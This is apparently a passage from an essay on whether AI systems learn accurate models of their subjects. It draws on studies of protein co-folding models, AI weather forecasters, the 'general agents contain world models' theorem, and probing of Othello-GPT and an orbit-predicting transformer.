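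AlphaFold2's successors include AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz. These "co-folding" models predict a protein's shape together with the position of a ligand, a smaller molecule, such as a drug, that binds to it. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that, on a standard benchmark, AlphaFold3 places the ligand within 2 ångströms of its true position 80.5% of the time, and 93.2% of the time if the user specifies the binding pocket. Traditional physics-based docking software does so about 60% of the time with the pocket specified.

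The predictions are also useful in practice. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* reports that researchers looking for new ligands found about as many with AlphaFold2's structures as with experimental ones, and that the ligands were of similar quality.

Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold2 to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures. This is a reason to be careful about claiming that it has learned the physics of folding. Some proteins fold only around a haem group, the iron-containing unit that carries oxygen in blood. AlphaFold2 can predict their folded shape even though its input does not include the haem. A correct physical calculation for the chain alone would give a different shape. AlphaFold2 therefore predicts what experimenters find, which is usually what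 biologists want, rather than what the given atoms would do by themselves.

### Did AlphaFold2 learn an energy function?

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, propose that AlphaFold2 has learned an approximate energy function, a score for how well a shape suits a sequence. On their account, AlphaFold2 can use this function to improve a shape step by step, and needs related sequences only to find a starting point near the best one. This would explain why it becomes much less accurate with fewer than about 30 related sequences, a drop that might otherwise suggest it infers shapes from the evolutionary record and has learned no physics.

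They tested this on 133 proteins, each with thousands of candidate shapes of varying accuracy, called "decoys". They gave AlphaFold2 the protein's sequence and one decoy at a time, but no related sequences. They also hid the decoy's amino acids so that the network could not match the two sequences. They then scored each decoy by multiplying together two of the network's confidence measures and the similarity between the decoy and the network's output.

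The average rank correlation between these scores and the decoys' accuracy was 0.925, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. A specialised machine-learning system reached 0.831, and the energy function in Rosetta, a widely used program based partly on physics, reached 0.760. If the network had learned nothing about which shapes suit a sequence, its scores would be unrelated to the decoys' accuracy. AlphaFold2 could recognise a good shape when given one, but its own predictions were poor without a decoy or related sequences.

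This is strong evidence that the network contains general information about which shapes suit which sequences, but weaker evidence that the information is physical. Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" for any function that has its best value at the true shape and generally tracks how likely other shapes are, rather than for literal thermodynamic energy. A network could rank decoys well from statistics about which amino acids are usually next to each other.

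*Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* reaches a similar view from a different task. AlphaFold's scores predicted which proteins bind to the protein LC8 and correlated with how strongly they bind in experiments. The study still concludes that the learned function probably resembles the natural one only near its minima, meaning close to shapes that proteins adopt. This resemblance is enough to judge a nearly correct structure, but it gives us little reason to trust the network when someone changes a protein's chemistry drastically.

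### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, made such changes. One test case was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. Positively charged amino acids in the enzyme hold ATP's negatively charged tail in place. The researchers replaced all 11 amino acids in contact with ATP and used four co-folding models to predict the new structure. They also ran physics-based simulations to check whether ATP would still bind.

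| Replacement for the 11 amino acids | Probability that ATP is bound, in simulation | Co-folding predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All four models place ATP in its site |
| Glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% | All four keep it in much the same position |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the site | 0% | Two keep it entirely inside the site, and the others still favour the site |
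| Amino acids with dissimilar properties | 0% | All four keep it in the site |

The glycine test is the weakest evidence against the models, since ATP still binds nearly half the time in the simulation. ATP should not bind at all in the last two tests. Several predicted structures also had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so they might have memorised it. But Masters and colleagues got similar results with a second protein, MEK1, and a ligand that were not in the training data. Three of the four models placed the ligand correctly in the unaltered protein, and still placed it there after each change.

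They then repeated the three changes on 285 protein-ligand pairs with AlphaFold3 alone. More than half of the ligands it had placed correctly stayed where they were. Among its more confident predictions, 78% placed the ligand correctly in the unaltered proteins, and 42% to 52% still had it in its original place after the changes. So AlphaFold3 responds to the contents of the binding site, but far less than it should.

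Masters and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Changing a few amino acids hardly affects the search for related proteins, so the models receive nearly the same evolutionary information, which indicates a working binding site. That information is usually reliable for natural proteins, because a protein whose relatives all bind ATP probably binds it too.

Masters and colleagues point out that the models could have put the ligand anywhere on the protein's surface. The old site may be a reasonable guess when the ligand has to go somewhere, but having to choose a position does not excuse overlapping atoms or high confidence in the result.

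Changes to the ligand gave more mixed results. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which made it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds. In simulation, the probability that it stayed bound fell from 91% to 81% with one methyl group and to 6% with two. AlphaFold3 moved the glucose out of its pocket gradually, while Boltz-1 still placed it close to the pocket with all five groups added. Chai-1 moved it out after the first group, which the researchers count as the right response, but their simulation suggests that this was too early. When they replaced ATP's negative tail with a positive one, AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1 moved the molecule partly out of the site, and the other two models hardly moved it.

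High benchmark scores are therefore evidence that co-folding models can predict where ligands sit in proteins similar to known ones, but not that the models get the forces between a ligand and its pocket right. A chemist designing a new binding site needs to know those forces.

### How GraphCast works

Traditional weather forecasts come from programs that solve equations for the motion of air. GraphCast, the system that Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel use as an example, learned instead from a detailed reconstruction of past weather. It takes the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and calculates the state six hours ahead by passing information between points on a mesh that covers the globe. It then uses each prediction as input for the next to extend the forecast to ten days.

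*GraphCast* (2022) reports that producing a forecast takes under a minute and that its forecasts were significantly better than those of the most accurate operational system of its kind on 90% of 1,380 measures. Newer models produce a range of possible forecasts instead of a single one. They include Google DeepMind's GenCast and FGN, Nvidia's FourCastNet 3, and AIFS-ENS from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves equations for large-scale air flow and uses a neural network for smaller processes such as clouds.

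### Disturbing an average atmosphere

*Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) tested Pangu-Weather, a network from the same period as GraphCast. Hakim and Masanam started from the average atmosphere of a season, which is smoother than any real day's weather, and added a disturbance in one place. In the real atmosphere, the effects of a disturbance spread outwards at limited speeds. They expected the network to produce changes all over the globe at once, because nothing in its training ruled that out.

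Disturbances introduced into the weather network spread much as theory predicts. In one test, researchers created an area of low pressure over the North Pacific with no wind around it. Air should first flow towards the low, and the Earth's rotation should then deflect it until it circles the low. After one hour, the network had wind of about 5 metres per second blowing inwards. After three hours, the wind had doubled in speed and turned clockwise, and after six it blew almost parallel to the lines of equal pressure. The wind turned more slowly at the equator, where the Earth's rotation has little effect on its direction.

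They also placed weak areas of low pressure in the tropical Atlantic. Those less than about 5 hectopascals deep did not intensify, while deeper ones grew into hurricanes. When the researchers removed all water vapour from the air, a low that had grown rapidly in the earlier test died away. Real hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapour, although the network does not explicitly represent condensation.

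Such tests are better evidence of physical accuracy than a good forecast, because the training data contained nothing like these starting conditions. But the agreement with theory and earlier studies is mostly qualitative. Hakim and Masanam chose the experiments themselves and did not compare the results with a physics-based model run from the same starting point. Their results support the claim that Pangu-Weather at least roughly represents how large weather systems develop and move.

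### The missing butterfly effect

Small errors in a weather forecast grow, and according to theory and physics-based simulations, the smallest ones grow fastest. They begin in places such as thunderstorms, spread to larger scales, and make the weather unpredictable after about two weeks, however good the observations are. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect.

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested Pangu-Weather for the butterfly effect. They ran five forecasts from slightly different starting conditions and measured how far the winds diverged. The starting differences were as large as the uncertainty in present-day observations in one set of runs, and a thousand times smaller in another. They did the same with ICON, a physics-based model.

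When the starting conditions differed by a realistic amount, ICON and Pangu-Weather roughly agreed on how far the forecasts spread apart. When the differences were tiny, the spread grew very rapidly within hours in ICON but only tripled in three days in Pangu-Weather, where it ended up about 100,000 times smaller. Anyone who relied on Pangu-Weather would conclude that better observations could extend weather forecasts without limit.

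After three days, Pangu-Weather's forecasts were nevertheless slightly better than ICON's, with a typical error in high-altitude wind of between 4.6 and 4.9 metres per second in all the experiments. Forecast accuracy could not reveal the problem, because today's observational errors are so large that the butterfly effect hardly matters. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect would dominate if those errors fell to 10 to 20% of their present size.

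Selz and Craig tested six AI models, including GraphCast and GenCast, in a 2026 follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early error growth, but it came from numerical noise, and in some cases it disappeared when they ran the same model on a different kind of processor.

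*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the missing butterfly effect and the accurate forecasts have the same cause. The training data leave out small, fast processes such as individual gusts and clouds. A network trained on these data learns how such processes affect large weather systems on average without having to represent the processes themselves, so it avoids the rapid errors they would cause.

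They tested this on a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but had no butterfly effect. Networks given all the variables at every time step had something close to a butterfly effect, but their forecasts were about seven times less accurate.

Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. Its four separate networks step forward by 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours. The 24-hour network makes useful forecasts for 9.3 days but has no butterfly effect. Errors grow more realistically in the one-hour network, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. Some of this loss may have a simpler cause, since the one-hour network takes 24 steps to cover a day and can add an error at each step.

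Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run the weather backwards. This should be practically impossible, just as nobody can tell from a cup of lukewarm coffee where the milk went in. Physics-based models break down quickly when run in reverse, but a network recovered past weather with some skill up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead for the equivalent forecast. The network had learned a smoother and more reversible atmosphere than the real one.

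These results are a problem for the premise that an AI system which represents its subject inaccurately will probably fail, because leaving out part of the physics seems to have made the forecasts better. A selective realist could reply that the success supports only what the network represents about large weather systems, which may well be accurate. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also caution that what we know about the butterfly effect comes largely from physics-based models, which have faults too, so a network whose behavior differs from theirs is not necessarily wrong about the atmosphere.

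*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in newer models. In the atmosphere, energy tends to pass from smaller swirls of air to larger ones. GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but did not show the expected transfer between scales. NeuralGCM, which has equations built in, did show the transfer but had too little energy at intermediate scales. All the runs started from a single date in June 2021, so the details might differ in other weather. Still, a test that measured only the amount of energy at each scale would have missed the first three models' failure to transfer it correctly.

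### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Forecasters most need accurate physics for events that have not happened before. Meteorologists use the term "gray swan" for an extreme event that is possible but absent from the record. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to create some by slightly changing the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. One resulting storm turned west, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Planners could use such storms to prepare for disasters, provided the model is right about storms it has no examples of.

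In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether a neural network can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained one version of FourCastNet on all the available data and another on the same data with every tropical cyclone of category 3 or above removed. The two versions forecast global weather about equally well, but the second could not accurately forecast category 5 storms. Its training data still included many weaker cyclones, but it had not learned from them how a very strong one develops.

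When the researchers removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean basin, the network could still forecast them there to some extent. It had apparently learned from similar storms in other oceans, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues call "translocation". The network therefore did more than memorise the weather of each place, which suggests that it represents something about cyclones in general. But it still needed storms of that strength somewhere in its training data.

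Newer models do well on actual cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN on 178 cyclones and found that the AI models in operational use improved on the European Centre's physics-based forecasts in several respects. Their relative advantage was larger near cyclones than over the whole globe. Most of those storms presumably resembled others in the training data, so forecasters have good reason to use these models in an ordinary hurricane season but much less reason to trust them on a storm stronger than any on record.

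## Must an agent that achieves many goals carry an accurate model of its environment?

A neural network that forecasts weather only makes predictions, and it can make good ones while leaving out part of the physics. An agent, such as a robot, also chooses actions to reach goals. That seems harder to do well without information about how the environment responds, and some researchers have tried to prove it impossible. If they are right, we can deduce from an agent's success that its model of the environment is accurate, without a base rate or a comparison of explanations.

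### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator keeps something steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that the proof shows much less than the title suggests, namely that under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby count this fixed pattern of responses as a model.

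But the pattern may be the same response to every state. Suppose a greenhouse always overheats when its vent is closed and never overheats when the vent is open. A vent nailed open regulates this greenhouse perfectly, so by this standard it is a model of the greenhouse, even though nobody could use it to predict a temperature.

### What the 2025 theorem assumes

Richens and colleagues define a world model more strictly, as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from each state to each other state, with a limit on how wrong the estimates can be. They prove, under three main assumptions, that one can work out such a model from the choices of any sufficiently capable agent.

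- **The environment** is a fully observed Markov process. It has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action, with probabilities that never change. The agent has at least two actions, and it can get from any state to any other.
- **The goals** are built from simple steps, such as reaching a certain state now, at the next moment or eventually. Steps can follow one another, as when a robot has to clean the kitchen and then return to its charger. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. Its depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence.
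- **The bound on failure** is a number δ between 0 and 1. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent is deterministic, meaning that it always makes the same choice given the same circumstances and goal. They assume nothing about how it works or how it was trained.

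### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door with probability 0.3, and we want to find this number by giving the robot goals and watching what it does. We have to offer it a choice whose best option depends on the probability. Asking it only to open the door won't help, because it will keep pressing the button whether the probability is 0.3 or 0.6.

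So we give it a goal with two alternatives:

- turn left, then press the button 20 times, with the door opening at most k times;
- turn right, then press the button 20 times, with the door opening more than k times.

The robot can close the door and return to the button between presses, and it has no deadline. It cannot influence how often the door opens after the first turn, so the first turn is in effect a bet.

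If k is 5, the first alternative succeeds with probability 0.42 and the second with probability 0.58, so the best possible robot turns right. If k is 6, the probabilities are 0.61 and 0.39, so it turns left. As we raise k from 0, the robot first turns left at 6, and dividing 6 by the 20 presses gives an estimate of 0.3. This estimate is exact because 0.3 × 20 is a whole number. In general, even the best possible robot's choices determine the probability only to within about 1/20.

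An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong place, but the bound on failure limits how far off it can be. Suppose δ is 0.3. When k is 5, turning left is about 71% as likely to succeed as turning right, so the bound allows either turn. When k is 4, turning left is only 31% as likely to succeed, so the robot has to turn right. When k is 6, it has to turn left. The switch therefore comes at 5 or 6, and our estimate is 0.25 or 0.3.

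We can repeat this for every state, action and result to recover the whole model.

### How accurate the model has to be

Let P be the true probability and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. The theorem states that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)] )

Each press of the button adds two steps to a goal, one for pressing it in the right state and one for the result, and the first turn adds one more. A goal with 20 presses therefore has a depth of 41. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.3, the error in the estimate is at most √(0.42/28), about 0.12. With 200 presses, the depth is 401 and the error is at most √(0.42/280), about 0.04.

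Greater depth can also make up for a high rate of failure. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if it maintains this rate to a depth of 2,801, the largest error is again about 0.04.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. Suppose pressing the button blows a fuse once in 1,000 presses. With a depth of 401 and δ = 0.3, the bound allows an error of about 0.0027, which is more than twice the true probability, so the agent's choices could be consistent with the fuse never blowing. This is a serious limitation if the rare event is the one we care about.

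### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound is uninformative at a depth of one, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate theorem about agents whose goals depend only on what happens immediately after their first action. Such an agent can be perfect even when nothing about a particular probability can be inferred from its choices.

The agent only needs to rank the actions. If a button opens a door more often than a lever does, the agent should press the button, whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.3 and 0.2. The proof uses an extreme case in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is equally good and any pattern of choices is compatible with any value of a given probability.

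Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, connects this to the weakness of the good regulator theorem. A constant response can be enough for immediate control, as with the greenhouse vent, but fails when a goal requires several coordinated steps.

### Random choices and hidden states

Many AI agents choose partly at random, and few can see everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

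For random choices, δ has to be below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to decide which way to turn succeeds half the time whatever k is, because the probabilities of the two alternatives add up to 1. The best possible agent can't do more than twice as well, so the coin-tosser meets the bound with δ = 0.5 although its choices contain no information about the door. Below one half, the agent has to favour the better alternative whenever the difference between them is large enough. For m attempts, the new bound is

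|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m

where L is the natural logarithm of 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ). The table compares the two bounds for P = 0.3 and δ = 0.3.

| Goal depth | Attempts | Largest error, deterministic agent | Largest error, agent that may choose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 20 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 401 | 200 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Cifuentes then proves that the second bound still holds if the agent sees only an unreliable signal of its state, or even the same signal in every state. He finds this counterintuitive, and it is hard to see how an agent that cannot tell where it is could have an accurate model of its surroundings.

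The goals have no deadline, and success depends on the true states, so an agent that wanders at random will sooner or later press the button in the right state 20 times, even if it never notices. Its only real decision is the first one, and to get that right it must in effect have the correct probability. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for slowness might make the result false, and that a perfect agent would not need the true probabilities if the goals concerned only what it can observe.

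Nayebi concludes that under partial observability, a low failure rate does not by itself let us recover the true probabilities. This is compatible with the earlier result, despite the apparent conflict, because Nayebi considers success that can be judged from observations, and different hidden processes can produce the same observations. He instead derives that a capable agent's memory must distinguish between pasts that lead to different observable futures.

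Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. We could let the robot choose between getting the door to open on the next press and getting it to stay shut for several presses in a row. If each press has a 0.3 probability of opening the door, the best possible robot will choose three presses with the door shut (probability 0.34) over one that opens it, but will choose one that opens it over four with the door shut (0.24). From these two choices alone, we can work out that the probability of a press opening the door is between 0.276 and 0.318.

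### Is there a model inside the agent?

We can recover a model from the agent's choices even if the agent has no separate part that stores the probabilities. For example, a robot could follow a printed list of the best action for every goal in every situation, calculated by an engineer who then threw away her notes. The list contains no probabilities, but we could still find the probability that the door opens by looking up which way the robot turns for each k. Similarly, someone could work out the length of the Moon's cycle from a tide table that never mentions the Moon.

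Richens and colleagues accept this, saying that the theorem proves that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Researchers have to look inside a network, for example with probes, to find out how it stores the information. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous" and says that one can regard even a set of rules for choosing actions as implicitly containing a model of the world.

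This affects what the theorem shows about how to build agents. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and intelligent machines can do without an internal one. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents, because learning to act well over many steps means learning a model anyway. They are right that the agent can't avoid acquiring the information, but Brooks could reply that the robot with the list never consults a model, and that engineers need not build one into it.

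The procedure can also recover a false model. Richens and colleagues show that if we assume only that an agent's choices are nearly the best ones according to its own internal model, their method returns that model, including any errors. We can conclude that the model is accurate only if we also know that the agent succeeds in the real environment.

### What a constructive empiricist could accept

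In the original theorem, the agent observes every state, so the model describes only how observable states follow one another. The model's accuracy is therefore close to what van Fraassen calls empirical adequacy, and he could accept the theorem without believing anything about unobservable things.

Cifuentes's version covers hidden states, but only because someone can check them when deciding whether the agent has reached its goal. Nobody can check a physicist's claims about electrons that way.

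Even a perfect model of this kind leaves out some causal information. Suppose a machine's state consists of whether it is hot and whether its warning light is on. Richens and colleagues point out that the probabilities of moving between states don't generally determine which of two simultaneous features causes the other. An agent can do without this information while the environment stays the same, but may need it after someone rewires the light. Richens and Everitt had shown in 2024 that an agent that adapts to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model. So adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one.

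Nayebi adds that we can't generally use the recovered model to answer questions about what would have happened. The model may contain the probability that the button opens the door and the probability that the lever does. But if the button has just failed, we can't tell from those probabilities whether the lever would have worked that time.

### Accurate only where the agent succeeds

The theorem covers goals up to depth n for every state and action, but the proof uses only a small selection of them. To recover one probability, we need the agent to do well only at the goals that test that probability. Doing well at them is no evidence about the agent's model of the rest of the environment.

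Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that the theorem's single bound on failure for all goals is unrealistic, because real agents are good at some things and bad at others. They prove that for any bound δ below 1, an imperfect agent will break it on some goal, perhaps a very deep one.

That proof is less damaging than it looks, because Richens and colleagues require the bound only up to a fixed depth. The proof also covers only deterministic agents that choose actions based on their current state and goal, with no memory of past actions. Such an agent would struggle with many ordinary sequences of tasks because it couldn't tell, for example, whether it had already cleaned the kitchen. The more general objection that competence is uneven still applies.

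Lu and colleagues propose certifying an agent's model one transition at a time. For a certified transition, they prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1/[2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

When failure is rare, this bound is much tighter than the original. In the experiments at a depth of 100, it guaranteed an error of at most 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the original bound. But the second term does not shrink as goals get deeper. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.3, that term alone is about 0.16, which is more than the original bound at a depth of 41.

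The method was also tested in a maze with 625 states. When a key and a door were placed at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When a pen and paper were placed at transitions that had failed certification, it often went round in circles.

To certify a transition, however, a tester needs its true probability or a good estimate. Lu and colleagues say a simulator or recorded data can often supply this. The method can then show where an agent is reliable, but it can't replace independent knowledge of the environment, because the tester needs that knowledge first.

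### Does any real system meet the premises?

Nobody appears to have shown that such an agent must carry an accurate model. Richens and colleagues tested their method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on 500 to 10,000 random steps. At every amount of training and every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee.

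The method worked fairly well anyway. With goals of depth 600, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.155 for the least trained agents to 0.031 for the most trained. But the researchers had built these agents to estimate the probabilities and plan with them. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model from an agent that has one, but it didn't test the method on agents built without one.

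Nayebi bounds the agent's average failure rather than its failure on every goal, a condition real agents are more likely to meet. This makes the guarantee weaker. With 200 attempts and an average failure of 4%, it allows an average error of roughly 0.18, plus a small further term.

The assumptions about the environment are also hard to satisfy outside a simulation. A robot that drops a vase can't return to the state in which the vase was whole, and the probability that a door opens changes as its motor wears out.

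Even if a system met the bound on failure, a tester would find this hard to confirm. Near the point where the robot should switch, the best possible agent succeeds only a little more than half the time. A robot that succeeds 61% of the time when k is 6 is doing as well as any agent could, but the tester can't tell this from its success rate unless she already knows how often the door opens. The theorem also assumes competence at a whole set of goals, and she has only a finite record of successes, so she must generalize from that record before she can apply the theorem.

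The goals in the proof are unusual too. They are bets on how often an action will have a certain result, and we can infer the probability of that result from the choices of an agent that wins such bets as often as possible. People mostly want AI systems to do things like book flights or repair programs. Richens and colleagues think other sets of tasks would probably also be enough to reveal a model, but they have not proved this for everyday tasks.

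## What do sequence models learn when they predict almost perfectly?

The theorem about general agents doesn't apply to sequence models, because they have no goals. They only predict the next item in a sequence, such as a word, a move in a game or the position of a planet. To find out what these models learn, researchers often train them on board games or simulated solar systems. The researchers know the rules of these systems exactly, so they can check whether anything inside the network corresponds to those rules.

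### Reading the board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on discs all over the board, and a single move can change the colour of many discs.

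Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of the squares where the players had moved, without the rules or a picture of the board. In new games, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It had not simply memorised games, since the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers left out of the training data every game that began with one particular opening move of the four possible.

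They then trained probes, which are simple models that estimate a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. Their best probe was wrong about whether a square was black, white or empty only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. If the errors were independent, a 1.7% error rate per square would mean the probe got the whole board right only about a third of the time.

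A probe can find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. The predictions did change to match, even for boards that no legal game could produce.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) compares the network to a bird that listens to a game and calls out legal moves. The bird's owner finds two kinds of seeds arranged in a grid that matches the board. When the owner moves a seed, the bird calls out different moves, just as altering the network's activity changes the moves it predicts.

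The result does not seem to depend on one model design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. The models also learned very similar features of the board.

### What a probe can miss

Li and colleagues also tried linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the network's internal numbers. These probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, hardly better than on an untrained network. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes work well if they are trained to detect "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) and "yours" instead of "black" and "white" (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023).

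Miller's weather puzzle arises here in a real network. A disc is "mine" if it is black and black is about to move, or if neither is true. Miller defined "Minnesotan" from "hot" and "rainy" in the same way. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the black/white description and the "mine"/"yours" description without losing information. But a researcher who used only linear probes for black and white would have concluded that the network contained little information about the board.

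Probes can also make a network look more sophisticated than it is. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, were surprised to find that a linear probe succeeds even on an Othello network with one layer. Such a network can do very little step-by-step calculation, so the probe's success is not evidence that the network updates the board move by move, as a player would.

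*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* compares linear probes with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Researchers don't have to choose these features in advance, but they still have to work out what each one means. In an Othello network, some features concerned the stability of discs, which earlier studies had not looked for.

### A collection of local rules

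None of this shows how the network works out the state of the board. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, researchers found evidence of many independent rules, each concerned with a small part of the board. For example, one rule might cover a move to a particular corner when the two squares next to it are occupied, and another might cover a similar move to the opposite corner. Their best guess was that the network has only such rules, though they could not exclude a single general method as well.

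A reader of the report suggested in a comment that a collection of special rules may be close to the best this kind of network can do, even though a person who learned Othello this way would seem to have missed the point of the game. Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it can carry out only eight steps in sequence. A program that replays a game has to update the board after every move, up to 60 times. With so few steps, applying many special rules at once may be more efficient.

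A large collection of local rules can still represent the board accurately. However, some rules may be wrong even if others are right, so success with one kind of position is weaker evidence about other kinds than it would be if the network used a single method.

### A network that predicts orbits

Kepler described the planets' paths very accurately as ellipses, and Newton later derived those ellipses from a law of force that also covers falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned only to describe the paths, as Kepler did, or has also learned a law like Newton's.

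The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 ranges and treated each range as a symbol, like a word. The recorded positions came to 20 billion symbols. The researchers used this data to train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The transformer had 109 million adjustable numbers.

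The network's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Its average squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had repeated each planet's last position.

### Testing how a network extrapolates

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics by giving it a few examples of a new task and seeing how it filled in the rest, rather than by looking inside it. A few examples are always compatible with many patterns, so the network's answers show which patterns it tends to extrapolate. This is why they call the test an inductive bias probe.

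In Othello, different lists of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers label each board 0 or 1 by the equivalent of tossing a coin, and fine-tune the network on 100 labelled lists of moves, which means training it a little further on the new task. They then ask it to label other lists, and repeat the whole procedure 100 times with new labels. They can't mark the answers right or wrong, because nothing determines the label of a board the network hasn't seen. Instead, they calculate two scores:

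- respecting the state = how often the network gives the same label to two lists that lead to the same board
- distinguishing the state = 1 − how often it gives the same label to two lists that lead to different boards

A network that based its labels on the board would always give the same label to lists that lead to the same board. For lists that lead to different boards, its labels should agree only about half the time, since they come from separate coin tosses. The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They need both because a network that gave every list the same label would score perfectly on lists that lead to the same board.

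Unlike an ordinary probe, this test gives the same result whether the researcher describes discs as black and white or as mine and yours, because it depends only on whether two boards are the same. But she still has to propose a world model to test, and she can't tell from a low score what the network has learned instead.

In the solar systems, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the network on simple functions of this state. The fine-tuned network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

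### Five laws of gravity

They also fine-tuned the network to predict forces. For the planets of our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and analyzed its predictions with symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The correct formula is Newton's, in which the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of the predictions.

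| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

In three of these formulas, the force doesn't depend on distance. The method itself can find the right law. When the researchers gave a simple predictor the true masses and positions, the program recovered Newton's formula from the predictor's output in all five samples.

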